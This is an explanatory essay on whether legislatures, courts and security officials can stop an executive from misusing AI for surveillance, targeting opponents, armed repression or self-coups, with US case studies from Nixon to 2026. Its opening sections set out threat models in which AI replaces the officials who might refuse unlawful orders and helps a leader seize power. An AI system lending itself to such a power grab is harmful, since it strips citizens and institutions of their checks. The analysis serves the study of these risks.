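# Whether democratic institutions and security professionals can check an executive's misuse of AI

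## What misuse of AI by an executive means, and who could stop it

The executive is the part of a state that carries out its decisions. It consists of a president or prime minister and the appointees who act on that person's orders. An executive misuses artificial intelligence (AI) when it uses the technology for purposes that the law or the constitution forbids, or to entrench itself in office. Rulers spied on their critics and sent troops against crowds long before computers existed, but to do so they needed lawyers, clerks, analysts and soldiers, some of whom refused. Scholars disagree about how much protection those refusals have given. AI bears on this disagreement because software can now do part of the work that the people who refused used to do.

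### Four forms of misuse

Mass surveillance of citizens means gathering and combining records on the general population without grounds to suspect the particular people in them. US agencies can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, as Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, pointed out in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). Each record reveals little on its own. AI's main contribution is that it can combine them automatically into a picture of anyone's life.

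A second form of misuse is selecting opponents for investigation or punishment. The state's investigators, auditors and prosecutors go after people because of their politics, and AI sorts and ranks the targets. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six AI systems in countries from the United States to China and describes how predictive tools can pick out dissenters before they have mobilised. The thresholds for suspicion are often so vague that they include ordinary protesters or a whole ethnic minority.

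Armed repression is the use of soldiers, police or weapons against people who oppose the government. AI can help find targets. A fully autonomous weapon also selects and attacks them without human involvement, so it acts without the critical judgment that Amodei says trained troops have.

The last form is unlawful retention of power, as when a leader overturns a lost election or shuts the legislature. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* summarises Amodei's list of tools that autocracies could use against their citizens. Two of them, strategic advice and propaganda tailored to each person over years, could help a leader keep power unlawfully. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from the research institute Forethought, adds a third use, finding legal weak points in constitutional safeguards.

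The evidence for the four kinds of misuse is uneven. Governments already have the tools for surveillance and selection. Tech Policy Press' *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts* reports that the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) listed more than 200 AI uses, deployed or in development, in January 2026, almost 40% more than six months earlier. Its immigration police, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), added 24 of them, some for processing tips and reviewing social media. ICE also signed a $5.7 million contract for AI software that monitors social media, according to Truthout's *ICE Just Spent Millions on a Social Media Surveillance AI Program*. These figures measure capacity, and an agency can also use the same tools for ordinary work. For armed repression and the seizure of power, AI's role is still mostly a forecast. Forethought's scenarios assume AI systems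 that surpass the best human experts and robots that can fully replace soldiers.

### Coups, self-coups and civilian control

Most scholars define a coup as an attempt by elites inside the power structure to remove the sitting leader, a definition *Leadership Transitions and Survival* credits to Powell and Thyne. The Chilean army's overthrow of Salvador Allende in 1973 is a standard example. *Power Grabs from the Top* (Goldsmith 2024) defines a self-coup, or autogolpe, as a rapid, illegal power grab by a national leader in office, aimed at weakening the institutions that could restrain that leader. It counts 147 self-coups between 1950 and 2022. An executive that misuses AI to stay in power is attempting a self-coup.

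Some writers use the term more loosely. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson, a co-author of the Forethought report, gives Venezuela as the best example. Over many years, its head of state packed the courts and the legislature with loyalists until no check was left. Goldsmith's definition leaves out such incremental takeovers, though they are common. *Incumbent takeovers*, a dataset of both slow and sudden power grabs by leaders in office, covers 495 events under 279 leaders between 1918 and 2019. The speed of a takeover matters to anyone who receives an order. Soldiers surrounding a parliament can see that a self-coup is under way, but a gradual takeover may never involve an order that any single official would recognise as the one to refuse.

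Political scientists John Joseph Chin and Joe Wright, writing in Asia Times in December 2024, counted 46 self-coup attempts by democratically elected leaders since 1945. More than four in five succeeded, compared with about half of ordinary coups. Most of the failures came when military and party elites refused to give the leader the help he needed. South Korea's President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on December 3, 2024 and sent troops to the National Assembly. All 190 members present, including 18 from Yoon's own party, voted to end martial law, and it lasted only a few hours.

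Officials who refuse orders are not always defending democracy. Under the principle of civilian control, elected leaders decide how armed force is used, even when officers think their decisions foolish. Much the same reasoning applies to spies and civil servants, since voters chose the president and did not choose them. *War of the Worst Case Scenarios*, a Just Security essay from the start of Donald Trump's first term, describes two fears. In the "Nixon scenario", an autocratic president turns the security agencies on domestic opponents. In the "Hoover scenario", named after the FBI director who kept files of embarrassing secrets on politicians, the agencies escape control and intimidate the people who are supposed to direct them. In the essay's own example, someone, probably inside the intelligence agencies, had leaked accounts of intercepted calls and brought down the president's national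 security adviser. The leak revealed facts that the public had an interest in knowing, but by a method close to Hoover's.

Civilian control does not require anyone to carry out a crime, so in principle it is compatible with refusing unlawful orders. In practice, it is hard to settle who decides whether an order is unlawful, and that decision must often be made quickly and with only some of the facts.

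### One order, from leader to effect

A president might give an order to find and track the organisers of a series of protests. A recent American investigation shows the route such an order takes, because a criminal case has made part of the file public. During an immigration crackdown in Minneapolis in early 2026, DHS agents investigated the groups protesting against it, in efforts named Operation Puppet Master and Project Whipple Shield. In June federal prosecutors charged 15 people with conspiring to impede the crackdown.

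Whether this was misuse is in dispute. Prosecutors allege blockades, thrown chunks of ice and the stalking of federal agents. ABC News' *Documents show federal surveillance operation in Minnesota targeted progressive groups, unions* (2026) reports that a defence lawyer, Kevin Riach, calls the investigation irrational and political. ICE's general position, given in a letter to Senator Edward Markey (ICE, 2026), is that it investigates people it reasonably believes to be involved in breaking federal law and that it respects peaceful protest. A proper investigation would go through the same steps, so the people at each step have to judge the order as well as carry it out.

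Government lawyers must first supply a legal basis for the order, or at least not object to it, because the agents who carry it out will want legal protection if a judge later questions them. The Minnesota investigations ran under a presidential memorandum, NSPM-7. According to Portside's *ICE Is Running One of the Largest Anti-Left Surveillance Operations* (2026), a repost of Ali Winston's report for WIRED, the memorandum instructs federal law enforcement to use every available tool against organisations and people who criticise the administration's policies.

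The next step is tasking, in which agency heads and supervisors turn a general wish into a case with a name, a budget and a staff. Homeland Security Investigations, a branch of ICE, paid for this case from an undercover programme begun in 2008 and assigned about 120 agents to it, 11 of them undercover. Any supervisor or budget officer involved could have asked whether a fund for serious criminal investigations was meant for such a case.

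The agents also need data that other people hold. They turned licence plates into lists of people who had attended gatherings, and they obtained years of certain financial records for unions and a climate group, the Sunrise Movement. They asked a money-transfer system run by the Federal Reserve to keep one of their requests secret indefinitely. When records are held separately, each custodian can refuse to hand them over, but pooling the records leaves fewer custodians who can refuse. University of Michigan STPP's *Understanding ICE Surveillance* (2026) found that DHS had paid Palantir, out of more than $113 million in federal money, to build "dashboards" on individuals from sources that used to be separate, including the tax service and Medicaid, the public health insurance programme. ICE has reportedly used a Palantir database to compile dossiers on protesters (Chen, 2026, *ICE is reportedly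 using a Palantir database to compile dossiers on protestors*).

Analysts interpret the data. A slide titled "The Conspiracy" in the Minnesota file shows 18 organisations, from a bicycle repair collective to the AFL-CIO, the country's largest federation of unions, and somebody had to decide that they belonged together. An honest analyst or agent can also record facts that do not suit the order. An undercover officer who sat in on a Sunrise Movement meeting in a library reported that the group had made clear its focus on "peaceful" protests. The defence now has that report.

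The last stage is action in the field, where agents watch, question and arrest people, and prosecutors decide whether to charge them. In Minnesota this ended in an indictment, which at least brings in a judge, but it doesn't have to end that way. In *ICE denies having a protester database*, Joffe-Block (2026) describes Xenia Pantos, a therapist in Maine who pulled over for a few minutes to watch immigration agents at work. Hours later, a man who said he was from DHS called Pantos's spouse and warned that people who did this were being added to a domestic terrorist watch list. DHS denies running any such database and would not comment on the couple's account. Pantos felt too scared to observe agents again, and no lawyer, prosecutor or court had to approve the call.

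### Checks inside and outside the executive

Checks from outside and inside the executive can interrupt this chain. The outside checks are the legislature, the courts, inspectors with real independence, and the voters. The inside checks are the officers, analysts, government lawyers, and civil servants involved at each step. The best-known legal argument for inside checks is *Internal Separation of Powers* (Katyal, 2006), which is about foreign affairs. It proposes overlapping departments, compulsory review of one agency's actions by another, job protection for a civil service "not beholden to any particular administration", reports to Congress, and an impartial referee for disputes between agencies.

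Each kind of check is weak alone, and outsiders are weak because they lack information. *White House Inspection* (2026), a law review article, points out that law has force only if someone can enforce it, and that nobody can enforce it against violations they do not know about. Just Security describes oversight of the intelligence agencies by Congress, the secret surveillance court and the inspectors general as largely reactive, since these bodies typically wait for an internal report or a public scandal. On this account, the main day-to-day guarantee of lawful conduct is the professional culture of mid-level career staff.

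An outsider may learn little by asking, as Congress's questions to ICE about protesters show. In February 2026 the agency's acting head, Todd Lyons, told a hearing, "There is no database for protesters." In April he again denied having such a database in a letter to members of Congress, but added that information from encounters with people ICE never arrested is kept as "an official government record". Senator Markey and Representative Maxwell Frost complained, in a letter released by Markey's office, that ICE's carefully worded answers kept Congress from finding out how far the surveillance went. The public learned far more from the Minnesota documents, which came out because agents had kept written records and a defence lawyer could go to court to get them.

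Insiders know what is happening, but a lone official who refuses to take part is easy to reassign or dismiss, and a leader can remove many at once in a loyalty purge. A statute that a legislature passed and a court will apply can protect such an official, as can a committee or newspaper that will take up the complaint. Outside institutions also depend on insiders, since a court's order to an agency takes effect only if people in the agency obey it. Tech Policy Press quotes a judge who wrote that ICE had probably violated more court orders in January 2026 than some federal agencies have in their entire existence. *The Interdependent Relationship Between Internal and External Separation of Powers* (Metzger, 2009) calls internal and external constraints mutually reinforcing, and if that is right, they can presumably also fail together.

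### The optimistic and the pessimistic position

Optimists point to the size of the state. *Complexity as Constraint*, an essay in the *Columbia Law Review*, argues that the scale of government and the diversity of interests within it work against concentrated power, whatever the exact design of the institutions. An unlawful project needs many people to carry it out, and some of them will refuse while others keep notes. On this view, armed force is the hardest power to misuse. Davidson told AXRP that US military personnel are loyal to the Constitution and strongly opposed to breaking the law, and that they expect their colleagues to be the same. A leader could therefore be stopped without mass disobedience, as long as a few people refuse at the right steps and a court or legislature is ready to act on their refusals.

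Pessimists reply that relying on many people to carry out orders is a safeguard only if the leader can't choose those people. Most self-coups succeed. People inside a regime also take cues from each other. Davidson, drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, explains that soldiers in a coup mostly want to end up on the winning side, so a minority can prevail by persuading everyone else that the outcome is settled, even when most of them privately object. The safeguard also depends on leaders needing people, and AI could remove that need. Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology*, which Magee quotes on The Health Care Blog, that current autocracies are limited by "the need to have humans carry out their orders".

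The success rate of self-coups is weaker evidence than it seems, because leaders presumably try when they expect to win. The rate omits attempts that leaders abandoned because they feared how the army or the attorney general would respond. Those would be the inside check's greatest successes, and they leave hardly any trace. Cases in which someone resisted an order are more informative, because they can show whether the refusal stopped the order or only delayed it until the leader found someone more willing, and what backing the refuser had at the time. When AI is in the chain, an assessment must also consider how many of the five steps still need a person who could refuse.

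## How officials refuse, delay or expose an order

Officials who object to an order can write a memo, delay, refuse, resign or go to the press. Each option has drawbacks for the official and causes problems for the leader, who can respond to it. Soldiers usually run the greatest risk because, unlike civilians, they can go to prison for disobeying a superior, so this section begins with the law that binds US forces.

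### What US law asks of soldiers

Everyone who joins the US armed forces swears to support and defend the Constitution. Enlisted members also swear to obey the orders of the president and of the officers above them, but officers do not. *Congress Must Define 'Unlawful Order' Under Military Law* (Maurer, 2026) quotes Mark Hertling, a retired general who regards the omission as deliberate. On this view, an officer's job includes judging whether a questionable order is legal.

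The Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal code for the armed forces, punishes disobedience of lawful orders. Wilfully disobeying a superior officer can bring five years' confinement in peacetime and death in time of war, according to the legal texts in The Orders Project's *A Sourcebook for Advising Military Personnel* (2025). Conscience and religion are no excuse. A court may also infer that an order to perform a military duty was lawful, so a soldier disobeys it "at the subordinate's peril". This inference does not extend to a patently illegal order, such as one to commit a crime. A military judge decides whether the order was lawful, but only after the soldier has obeyed or disobeyed it.

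Troops' duty to refuse orders is narrower than their duty to obey them. Under the Defense Department's law of war manual, they must refuse clearly illegal orders to commit war crimes, such as an order to fire on the shipwrecked, but need not screen other orders for doubtful points of law. Maurer points out that the military code contains no crime of failing to disobey, though many accounts describe disobeying an unlawful order as a legal duty in itself. Soldiers are instead liable for crimes they commit on orders. They can plead obedience as a defence, but the plea fails if they knew that the order was unlawful or if "a person of ordinary sense and understanding" would have known. A court-martial convicted Lieutenant William Calley under this rule for the massacre of civilians at My Lai in Vietnam. The court held that even the most ignorant soldier in Vietnam would have known that the order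 was illegal, according to a passage quoted in War on the Rocks.

The main disobedience articles in the Uniform Code of Military Justice cover only orders from members of the armed forces, except for published general orders, and the president is a civilian. Maurer (2024), in *Governing Military Norm-Defiance in a Norm-Defying Presidency*, concluded that the code does not clearly limit disobedience of lawful orders from the president or the secretary of defense. The few generals who deal directly with those two may therefore have more legal room to disobey than a private has. Rachel VanLandingham, writing in War on the Rocks, thinks these generals are also the only people in uniform with any practical room to resist.

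### Orders that are lawful but wrong

Few orders are as plainly illegal as Calley's. Maurer gives the harder example of a drone operator who is ordered to fire on a boat that allegedly carries drugs. The order comes down the proper chain of command, relates to a military mission, and violates none of the operator's own rights. Most outside experts thought the US strikes on such boats in 2025 were illegal, but to reach that conclusion alone, the operator would have to work out the limits of the president's constitutional powers and the effect of several treaties.

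A government legal opinion makes refusal harder still. Maurer, who has both received orders and advised on them, suggests that troops seldom question an order when it comes from someone of much higher rank, the task is routine, and they trust that the superior has taken legal advice. An official opinion gives them reason for that trust. It would presumably also help them in court, since an ordinary person can hardly be expected to know the law better than the Justice Department. Soon after returning to office in 2025, President Trump issued an executive order that allows only the president and the attorney general to give authoritative interpretations of law for the executive branch. Just Security's *The Crisis in Uniform* concludes that, for the armed forces, the law is now what those two people say it is. Civilian courts can disagree, but usually long after the troops have acted.

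Other orders do damage without breaking any law. *The Discipline of Refusal* (Shulkitas, 2026) describes emergency powers with a real basis in statute, deployments that the wording of a law allows but lawmakers never intended, and loyalty tests disguised as routine personnel decisions. Each looks minor on its own, and the officer who handles one may never see the others. Together they amount to what Shulkitas calls constitutional corrosion, the use of lawful discretion to stop an institution from doing its constitutional job or to turn loyalty to an office into loyalty to a person or party.

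Officers have a clear rule for manifestly unlawful orders but no comparable rule for lawful orders they think corrosive. Shulkitas does not want them to refuse, because an army that refused every such order would have placed itself above the elected government. Shulkitas instead proposes "deliberative friction", in which an officer with a credible constitutional concern puts it in writing, gives it to the commander and sends a copy to an inspector general. This does not block the order, since the commander still decides and may well go ahead. But an inspector or a committee of Congress can compare the signed memo with records from other units and look for a pattern. How well the procedure works depends on the inspector who receives the memo.

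### The means of resistance

A legal objection is the safest way to resist. Under Army doctrine, soldiers should seek legal counsel on complicated questions, so an officer who does so breaks no rule and risks a career rather than prison. That risk can still keep people quiet, which is why Baumgartner, Chamberlin and colleagues (2026), in *When Military Leaders Fear Speaking Up, Everyone Is at Risk*, argue that officers need to be able to raise legal concerns without fear of retaliation. Once an objection is on file, the leader can no longer claim ignorance, and people further down the chain become nervous. The leader can respond by finding a more agreeable lawyer or dismissing the one who objected, or can act before anyone objects. In February 2025, months before the boat strikes, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth fired the top lawyers of the Army and Air Force, claiming they would be "roadblocks",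 as Maurer recounts. The strikes then went ahead despite objections from senior military lawyers. The head of Southern Command, who had also expressed reservations, retired early.

An official can also ask for the order in writing. The leader must then either sign a document that a prosecutor may one day read or drop the matter. Soldiers may ask for clarification, but they have no general right to a written order. Under the courts-martial manual, an order can take any form as long as it is understandable, and a soldier must comply at once unless the order allows for delay. A leader can therefore respond by repeating the order aloud. The official can still write a memo of the conversation, and *The Crisis in Uniform* advises commanders to put their concerns in writing.

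Officials who carry out an order slowly face no penalty until someone notices. Just Security's *What Do Future U.S. Generals Think About Dissent, Disobedience, and Resignation?* reports a survey of 221 officers at three of the US war colleges, which most future generals attend. About 35% supported "slow-rolling" an order they considered immoral. Officials reportedly did this several times in Trump's first term. The defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs delayed military options against Iran and Syria, and an ambassador gave the State Department a false figure for US troops in Syria so that the total would seem to be under the White House's cap.

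When officials delay an order, the leader loses time and, often without knowing it, control of the policy. Military law treats deliberate delay as dereliction of duty, punishable by up to six months' confinement. But it exempts honest ineptitude, and a superior may struggle to tell the two apart. A suspicious leader can set deadlines, demand reports, or bypass the official by giving the task to another person, unit or contractor. If the delay fails, a court or committee has little to review, because the official never put an objection on record.

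Open refusal halts the order, at least until the leader finds a replacement. It is also the most dangerous course for a soldier, since the chain of command that gave the order would lead the prosecution, as Project On Government Oversight's *Refusing Unlawful Orders* notes. Prosecution is risky for the leader too, because a judge would have to rule on whether the order was lawful. But leaving the refusal unpunished might encourage others. Air Force Times' *4 in 5 US troops surveyed understand duty to disobey illegal orders* (2025) describes research by the criminologist Eva Whitehead, who studied real cases and found that one soldier's disobedience makes it easier for others to find the courage to disobey. Those who refused openly had the most effect. A leader can avoid both a court ruling and further refusals by quietly transferring the soldier, or by frightening people beforehand. In November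 2025 six members of Congress with military or intelligence backgrounds told troops in a video that they could refuse illegal orders. Trump called this "seditious behavior, punishable by death", according to Asia Times' *When US troops refuse illegal commands* (2025).

Civil servants are in a better legal position because federal law protects those who refuse illegal orders, but most do not know they have this right, according to Brookings' *When told to break the law, must feds just follow orders?*

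Refusing as a group carries more weight, but soldiers who do it with intent to override lawful military authority commit mutiny, for which the maximum penalty is death. Civilians can threaten to resign together, as senior Justice Department officials were ready to do in 2004 over the secret surveillance programme Stellar Wind. They lose nothing if the leader gives way, but if they have to resign, they can no longer see what happens inside the government, and the leader faces a scandal and vacancies to fill. The threat means little to a leader who wants these people gone. In September 2025 Hegseth told hundreds of senior officers that if his words made their hearts sink, they should "do the honorable thing and resign". Officers who leave individually may not cause much trouble either, since about 53% of those in the war-college survey said they would prefer to resign quietly.

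Reporting to an inspector general or to Congress brings in someone with the power to investigate. A federal statute, section 1034, protects service members' lawful communications of this kind, but Alexander Vindman's case suggests that such protection is limited in practice. Vindman, an Army lieutenant colonel on the National Security Council staff, raised concerns with his superiors there in a matter involving a hold on funding for Ukraine, and later testified to Congress under subpoena. Some officials had read a White House letter to the House Speaker as strong guidance not to take part, though several testified anyway. The affair led to Trump's impeachment and acquittal. It also shortened Vindman's military career, even though he had gone through the proper channels.

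A leak to the press is the hardest form of exposure for a leader to undo, but it can put the official in prison. The Obama administration used the Espionage Act of 1917 against leakers eight times in its first term, compared with three times in the previous 92 years, according to Glennon (2014), in *National Security and Double Government*. John Kiriakou, a former CIA officer, was sentenced to 30 months in prison for disclosing a covert colleague's identity to a journalist. The government also seized two months of records for more than twenty Associated Press phone lines. Leaking is also hard to reconcile with democratic control, because an anonymous official decides alone what the public should know.

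### When an official obeys

In *Armed Servants* (2003), the political scientist Peter Feaver treats civil-military relations as a principal-agent problem, the economist's model of an employer who depends on an employee but cannot always watch them. The elected leader is the principal and the military is the agent. The agent can "work" by doing what the leader wants in the way the leader wants it, or "shirk" by doing anything from dragging its feet to refusing outright.

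In its simplest form, the choice depends on three quantities. Let c be the personal cost of obeying, including a bad conscience, a damaged reputation and the risk of later prosecution. Let p be the probability that the leader detects disobedience and punishes it, and let L be the loss that the punishment would bring. The agent obeys when

p × L > c

Suppose an officer rates losing their career as a harm of 100 and obeying a certain order as a harm of 30. If the leader would catch a quiet delay and end the officer's career one time in five, the expected harm of delaying is 20, so the officer delays. If closer monitoring raises the chance to one in two, the expected harm rises to 50 and the officer obeys.

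Monitoring is most effective against hidden resistance. Someone who refuses openly isn't hiding, so p depends only on whether the leader dares to punish them. Open refusal would probably come mainly from people with a very high c (such as an officer who finds the order abhorrent) or a low L (such as one about to retire).

Dismissing an official makes the threat of punishment credible to everyone who keeps their job, and it lets the leader fill the vacancy with someone who approves of the order. That person's c is close to zero, so the leader hardly needs to monitor them. A leader can also lower c for existing staff by removing the fear of prosecution. The president can pardon any federal crime, including offences under the military code, and *The Crisis in Uniform* notes that Trump pardoned or granted clemency to service members accused or convicted of war crimes. The rule under which Calley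 was convicted raises c for anyone ordered to commit a crime, and job protection for officials reduces L.

This simple version treats each official's decision separately, so it leaves out the effect Whitehead found, in which one refusal changes the calculation for everyone who sees it. The same inequality also describes both an officer who blocks a self-coup and one who sabotages a lawful policy, so it doesn't distinguish justified resistance from unjustified resistance.

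### What troops say they would do

The Human Security Lab at the University of Massachusetts Amherst polled 818 active-duty US service members about such orders between June 13 and June 30, 2025. UMass Amherst (2025) reports as its main result that 80% understand their duty to uphold the Constitution, human rights and humanitarian law even if their orders violate them. This figure appears to be what remains after subtracting the 9% who said that they would "obey any order", the 9% who did not know and the 2% who had no comment. It measures how many troops recognise that some orders call for disobedience, which is much weaker than a promise to disobey.

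The lab also asked troops to describe unlawful orders in their own words. About a quarter wrote of a duty to disobey orders that were obviously wrong, criminal or unconstitutional. Just over 40% gave specific examples. The most common was harming civilians, which 26% mentioned. Others named torturing prisoners or harming US troops, and a few mentioned domestic political uses of the military, such as carrying out deportations. Some did not expect US law to help much, including one who wrote that "the new laws will allow it."

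The percentages are lower for questions about particular acts. One question, as OpenVoiceNews' *U.S. Troops Navigate Duty Amid Illegal Orders* (2025) paraphrases it, asked which acts respondents would consider so obviously unlawful that they would have to disobey. Only 45% chose shooting unarmed civilians, 37% chose torturing prisoners, and 27% chose deportation without due process, the act on the list most like an order a government might give at home.

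Even these answers were unstable. When the lab asked troops straight away about an order to drop a nuclear bomb on a civilian city, 69% said they would obey, compared with 56% of those who had first answered questions about the duty to disobey. A reminder that shooting civilians violates international law raised willingness to disobey by 8 percentage points. These results are encouraging for people who train soldiers, but pressure from a commanding officer may change attitudes just as easily.

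Real orders also rarely make the crime explicit. They come with a stated military purpose and perhaps a legal opinion, and the soldier has to decide quickly among comrades who seem ready to obey. In UMass Amherst's *Carpenter Pens Column on Unlawful Orders*, Charli Carpenter, who directs the lab, says whether troops would actually disobey is "a murkier question". The survey could also underestimate refusal, since people who would never refuse alone might follow someone who does.

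### The democratic objection

The war-college survey raises the opposite worry, that officers may be too ready to resist. Just over 87% of respondents thought that under certain circumstances top officers could disobey a lawful order that was immoral or unwise and still be loyal to a higher good. About 36% said they would probably resign if civilian leaders insisted on an unnecessary war with unachievable aims, though that decision belongs to elected leaders. Fewer than a fifth of the students at three colleges responded, so the exact figures deserve some caution. The survey's author warns that officers with this attitude might also act on their own doubts about whether an election was legitimate.

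Rasmussen and Kwan (2026), in *Who Checks the President?*, argue that elected officials, constitutional institutions and the American people should check contentious policies, and that the military should stay out of it. Kori Schake, writing in Lawfare, argues that if soldiers decide constitutional disputes between their elected superiors, they hold the balance of power among those superiors, which itself endangers democracy. An elected president is also entitled to carry out a partisan programme, and calling a policy political does not make it unlawful, as *Yes, the law of military orders matters, and here's how* (2024) points out.

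General Mark Milley's reported conduct as chairman of the Joint Chiefs shows how officials' resistance to orders can go wrong even with good intentions. Milley allegedly assured House Speaker Nancy Pelosi that he would prevent unwarranted use of the military, and told command-centre staff to involve him personally in any order for military action. The chairman is by law an adviser, and Dehn (2022), in *The Good Officer*, considers the assurances much broader than that role allows. If the account is right, Milley was creating a veto point (a step at which one person's refusal stops an order) that Congress had not provided for.

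Glennon goes further and calls presidents' control of security policy "nominal". The theory of "double government", adapted from the Victorian writer Walter Bagehot, holds that Congress, the courts and the president appear to be in charge, but a network of officials who manage the security agencies sets policy. The evidence is the continuity of policy from George W. Bush to Barack Obama, who kept the Guantánamo Bay prison open, continued or expanded much of the surveillance, and authorised about six times as many drone strikes in Pakistan as Bush had. If officials can hold a president to existing policy like this, they can block reforms as easily as abuses of power.

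However, continuity alone does not prove who decided. Obama may have come to agree with some of these policies, and Congress also influenced policy on Guantánamo. The theory also does not fit 2025 well, when a president dismissed senior military lawyers and ordered strikes that others had objected to.

The Supreme Court gave supporters of military resistance a new argument in *Trump v. United States* (2024), which held that a president is immune from prosecution for acts within his core constitutional powers. Ghiotto (2025), in *(Un)Lawful Orders*, asks what other checks then remain against a president who uses troops for criminal ends, and concludes that the military should be the final one. Immunity removes one reason for a president to hold back, but it gives officers no new authority, and they could already refuse manifestly unlawful orders.

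Ingber (2018), in *Bureaucratic Resistance and the National Security State*, argues that those who fear officials and those who put their faith in them both overestimate officials' practical power, which superiors, rival offices and outside bodies all constrain. Ingber counts as resistance any action or inaction inside the executive branch that hinders it, including the ordinary friction of a large organisation. Much of the power to resist has a democratic source. Congress gives some decisions to particular officials, protects some of those who object, and created the channel through which an officer can take a complaint to an inspector general. Courts are another source of authority, and presidents set up internal procedures that later slow them or their successors down.

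This answers the democratic objection well when officials use powers that somebody accountable gave them, as when they raise legal objections, report to Congress or refuse plainly criminal orders. It is a much weaker defense of the ambassador who misreported troop numbers, because no statute permits that and the president could not overrule a decision he did not know about. Ingber also does not think that internal resistance can replace Congress and the courts. Officials draw much of their power from those institutions, so she does not expect their resistance to outlast a failure of both.

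## When intelligence, tax and justice officials resisted, and when they did not

Agencies that watch, investigate and prosecute people do much of their work in secret, so the public usually learns how officials responded to a dubious order only after someone forces the agencies to open their files. The most thorough American effort to do so was by the Church Committee, a Senate committee chaired by Frank Church that investigated the intelligence agencies in 1975 and 1976. Its reports describe officials who blocked a president and officials, sometimes the same ones, who went along with illegal surveillance for decades.

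### The Huston Plan

In June 1970, after a year of riots and large antiwar demonstrations, President Richard Nixon asked the heads of four intelligence agencies how to get better information on domestic dissenters. Tom Charles Huston, a White House aide, chose the most extreme options they listed. His plan, known as the Huston Plan, would have let the agencies monitor Americans' international communications, read their mail, break into dissenters' homes and watch students more closely. Huston warned in writing that the break-ins were "clearly illegal" and amounted to burglary, but he thought they were worth the risk. Nixon approved the plan through his chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, and Huston sent the agencies their instructions on July 23, according to the Church Committee's *Supplementary Detailed Staff Reports on Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976).

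J. Edgar Hoover, the director of the FBI, was furious. He went to the attorney general, John Mitchell, who had never heard of the plan. Hoover then wrote that the FBI would carry it out only with explicit approval from Mitchell or the president, in effect asking a superior to take responsibility in writing. Two defence intelligence officers had already joked that Nixon and Haldeman "didn't have the guts" to sign the instructions themselves. Mitchell told Nixon that the risk of exposure outweighed the likely benefit, and the White House recalled the instructions on July 27, four days after they went out.

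Hoover was no defender of civil liberties. His agents had carried out break-ins for years before he stopped them in 1966, and he continued to run COINTELPRO, an FBI programme to disrupt and discredit civil rights groups, antiwar groups and others. Intelligence officials who spoke to the Church Committee mostly attributed the end of the break-ins to fear of scandal. Senate hearings in 1965 had turned opinion against wiretapping. Hoover had also passed the compulsory retirement age, so his job came up for renewal every year. The Huston Plan threatened him with embarrassment and with a new interagency committee in which the other agencies could outvote him.

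Hoover's objection led Nixon to withdraw his formal approval of the order within two weeks of giving it (the approval still featured later in the articles of impeachment), but the surveillance of dissenters continued and in some respects grew. The CIA went on opening mail under a programme that the agencies had hidden from Nixon even while inviting him to authorise it. The FBI lowered the minimum age for its campus informants, and by December 1970 the White House had an interagency committee much like the one Hoover had opposed. Hoover's motives made little difference to whether the order went ahead, but they mattered more afterwards, because an official who was protecting his bureau had no reason to object when the agencies did similar things quietly.

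### Nixon and the tax service

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) holds financial details on most Americans and can burden them with audits. Nixon's staff wanted to use it against his opponents, but a 1952 reform had left the commissioner as the agency's only political appointee, as Tax Notes' *Nixon Aide Tried to Weaponize the IRS by Pressuring the Commissioner* (2023) explains. Nixon removed his first commissioner, Randolph Thrower, after repeated clashes over politically motivated audits. He wanted a successor who would "go after our enemies and not go after our friends", according to a White House tape quoted by Tax Notes.

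Nixon's next IRS commissioner, Johnnie Walters, disappointed him. On September 11, 1972, White House counsel John Dean gave Walters a list of people to investigate, many of them supporters of Nixon's election opponent, George McGovern. The list had 575 names, according to The Herald, an Indiana newspaper. Walters told Dean that acting on the list would be "disastrous" and took it to Treasury secretary George Shultz, who looked at it briefly and told him to do nothing, according to Time's *More Evidence*. Nixon vowed to get rid of Walters after the election. Walters resigned the following spring and gave the list to congressional investigators. His successor, Donald Alexander, announced that the White House had appointed the wrong man if it had wanted someone responsive to its demands.

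The enemies list apparently never led to the harassment it was meant to produce. But between 1969 and 1973 the IRS had its own unit for investigating political activists, the Special Service Staff. When the Church Committee questioned Alexander, who had abolished the unit soon after taking office, it heard that the unit had kept files on about 8,000 people and 3,000 organisations. According to Time, the names came from an FBI request. The Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976) says that the IRS had little legal basis for resisting such pressure and did not always try.

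The agency that refused to act on Dean's 575 names was already working through a list many times as long. It may have treated the two requests differently because of how they looked. Dean was the president's lawyer, and his list arrived two months before an election, so its purpose was obvious. A request from the FBI was routine business between agencies, and the official handling it could assume that someone else had checked whether it was proper.

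### The Watergate investigation

In June 1972, police caught burglars working for Nixon's re-election campaign in the Democratic Party's offices at the Watergate building. Six days later, Nixon approved a plan for the CIA to steer the FBI away from tracing the money behind the burglary. At the White House's request, the CIA's deputy director, Vernon Walters, told the acting FBI director, Patrick Gray, that following the money into Mexico might expose CIA operations.

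Dean then asked for more help, including CIA money for the burglars' bail and salaries. Walters refused, with the support of his director, Richard Helms. Gray wanted the CIA's objection in writing before he would keep holding back his agents. Walters would not sign a false statement, and on July 6 he told Gray that the CIA had no reason to stop the investigation. By then the CIA had obstructed the inquiry for about two weeks. A tape of Nixon approving the plan became public in August 1974, and he resigned within days.

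The best-known refusal of the period did not stop the president's order from being carried out. Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor investigating Watergate, had demanded White House tapes, and on October 20, 1973, Nixon ordered Attorney General Elliot Richardson to dismiss him. Richardson had promised the Senate that he would remove Cox only for extraordinary improprieties, so he resigned. His deputy, William Ruckelshaus, also refused and left. The third in line, Robert Bork, dismissed Cox that evening. The departures and the dismissal became known as the Saturday Night Massacre.

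Nixon needed only one official with the legal power to dismiss Cox, and he found one within hours, though only after losing his attorney general, Richardson, and deputy attorney general, Ruckelshaus. Their public departures did not save Cox, but they made his dismissal hard for Congress and the public to ignore. Congress began considering impeachment, and the outcry forced Nixon to accept a new special prosecutor, Leon Jaworski, less than two weeks after the dismissal. Jaworski pursued the same tapes, and in July 1974 the Supreme Court unanimously ordered Nixon to hand them over.

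### Government lawyers after 2001

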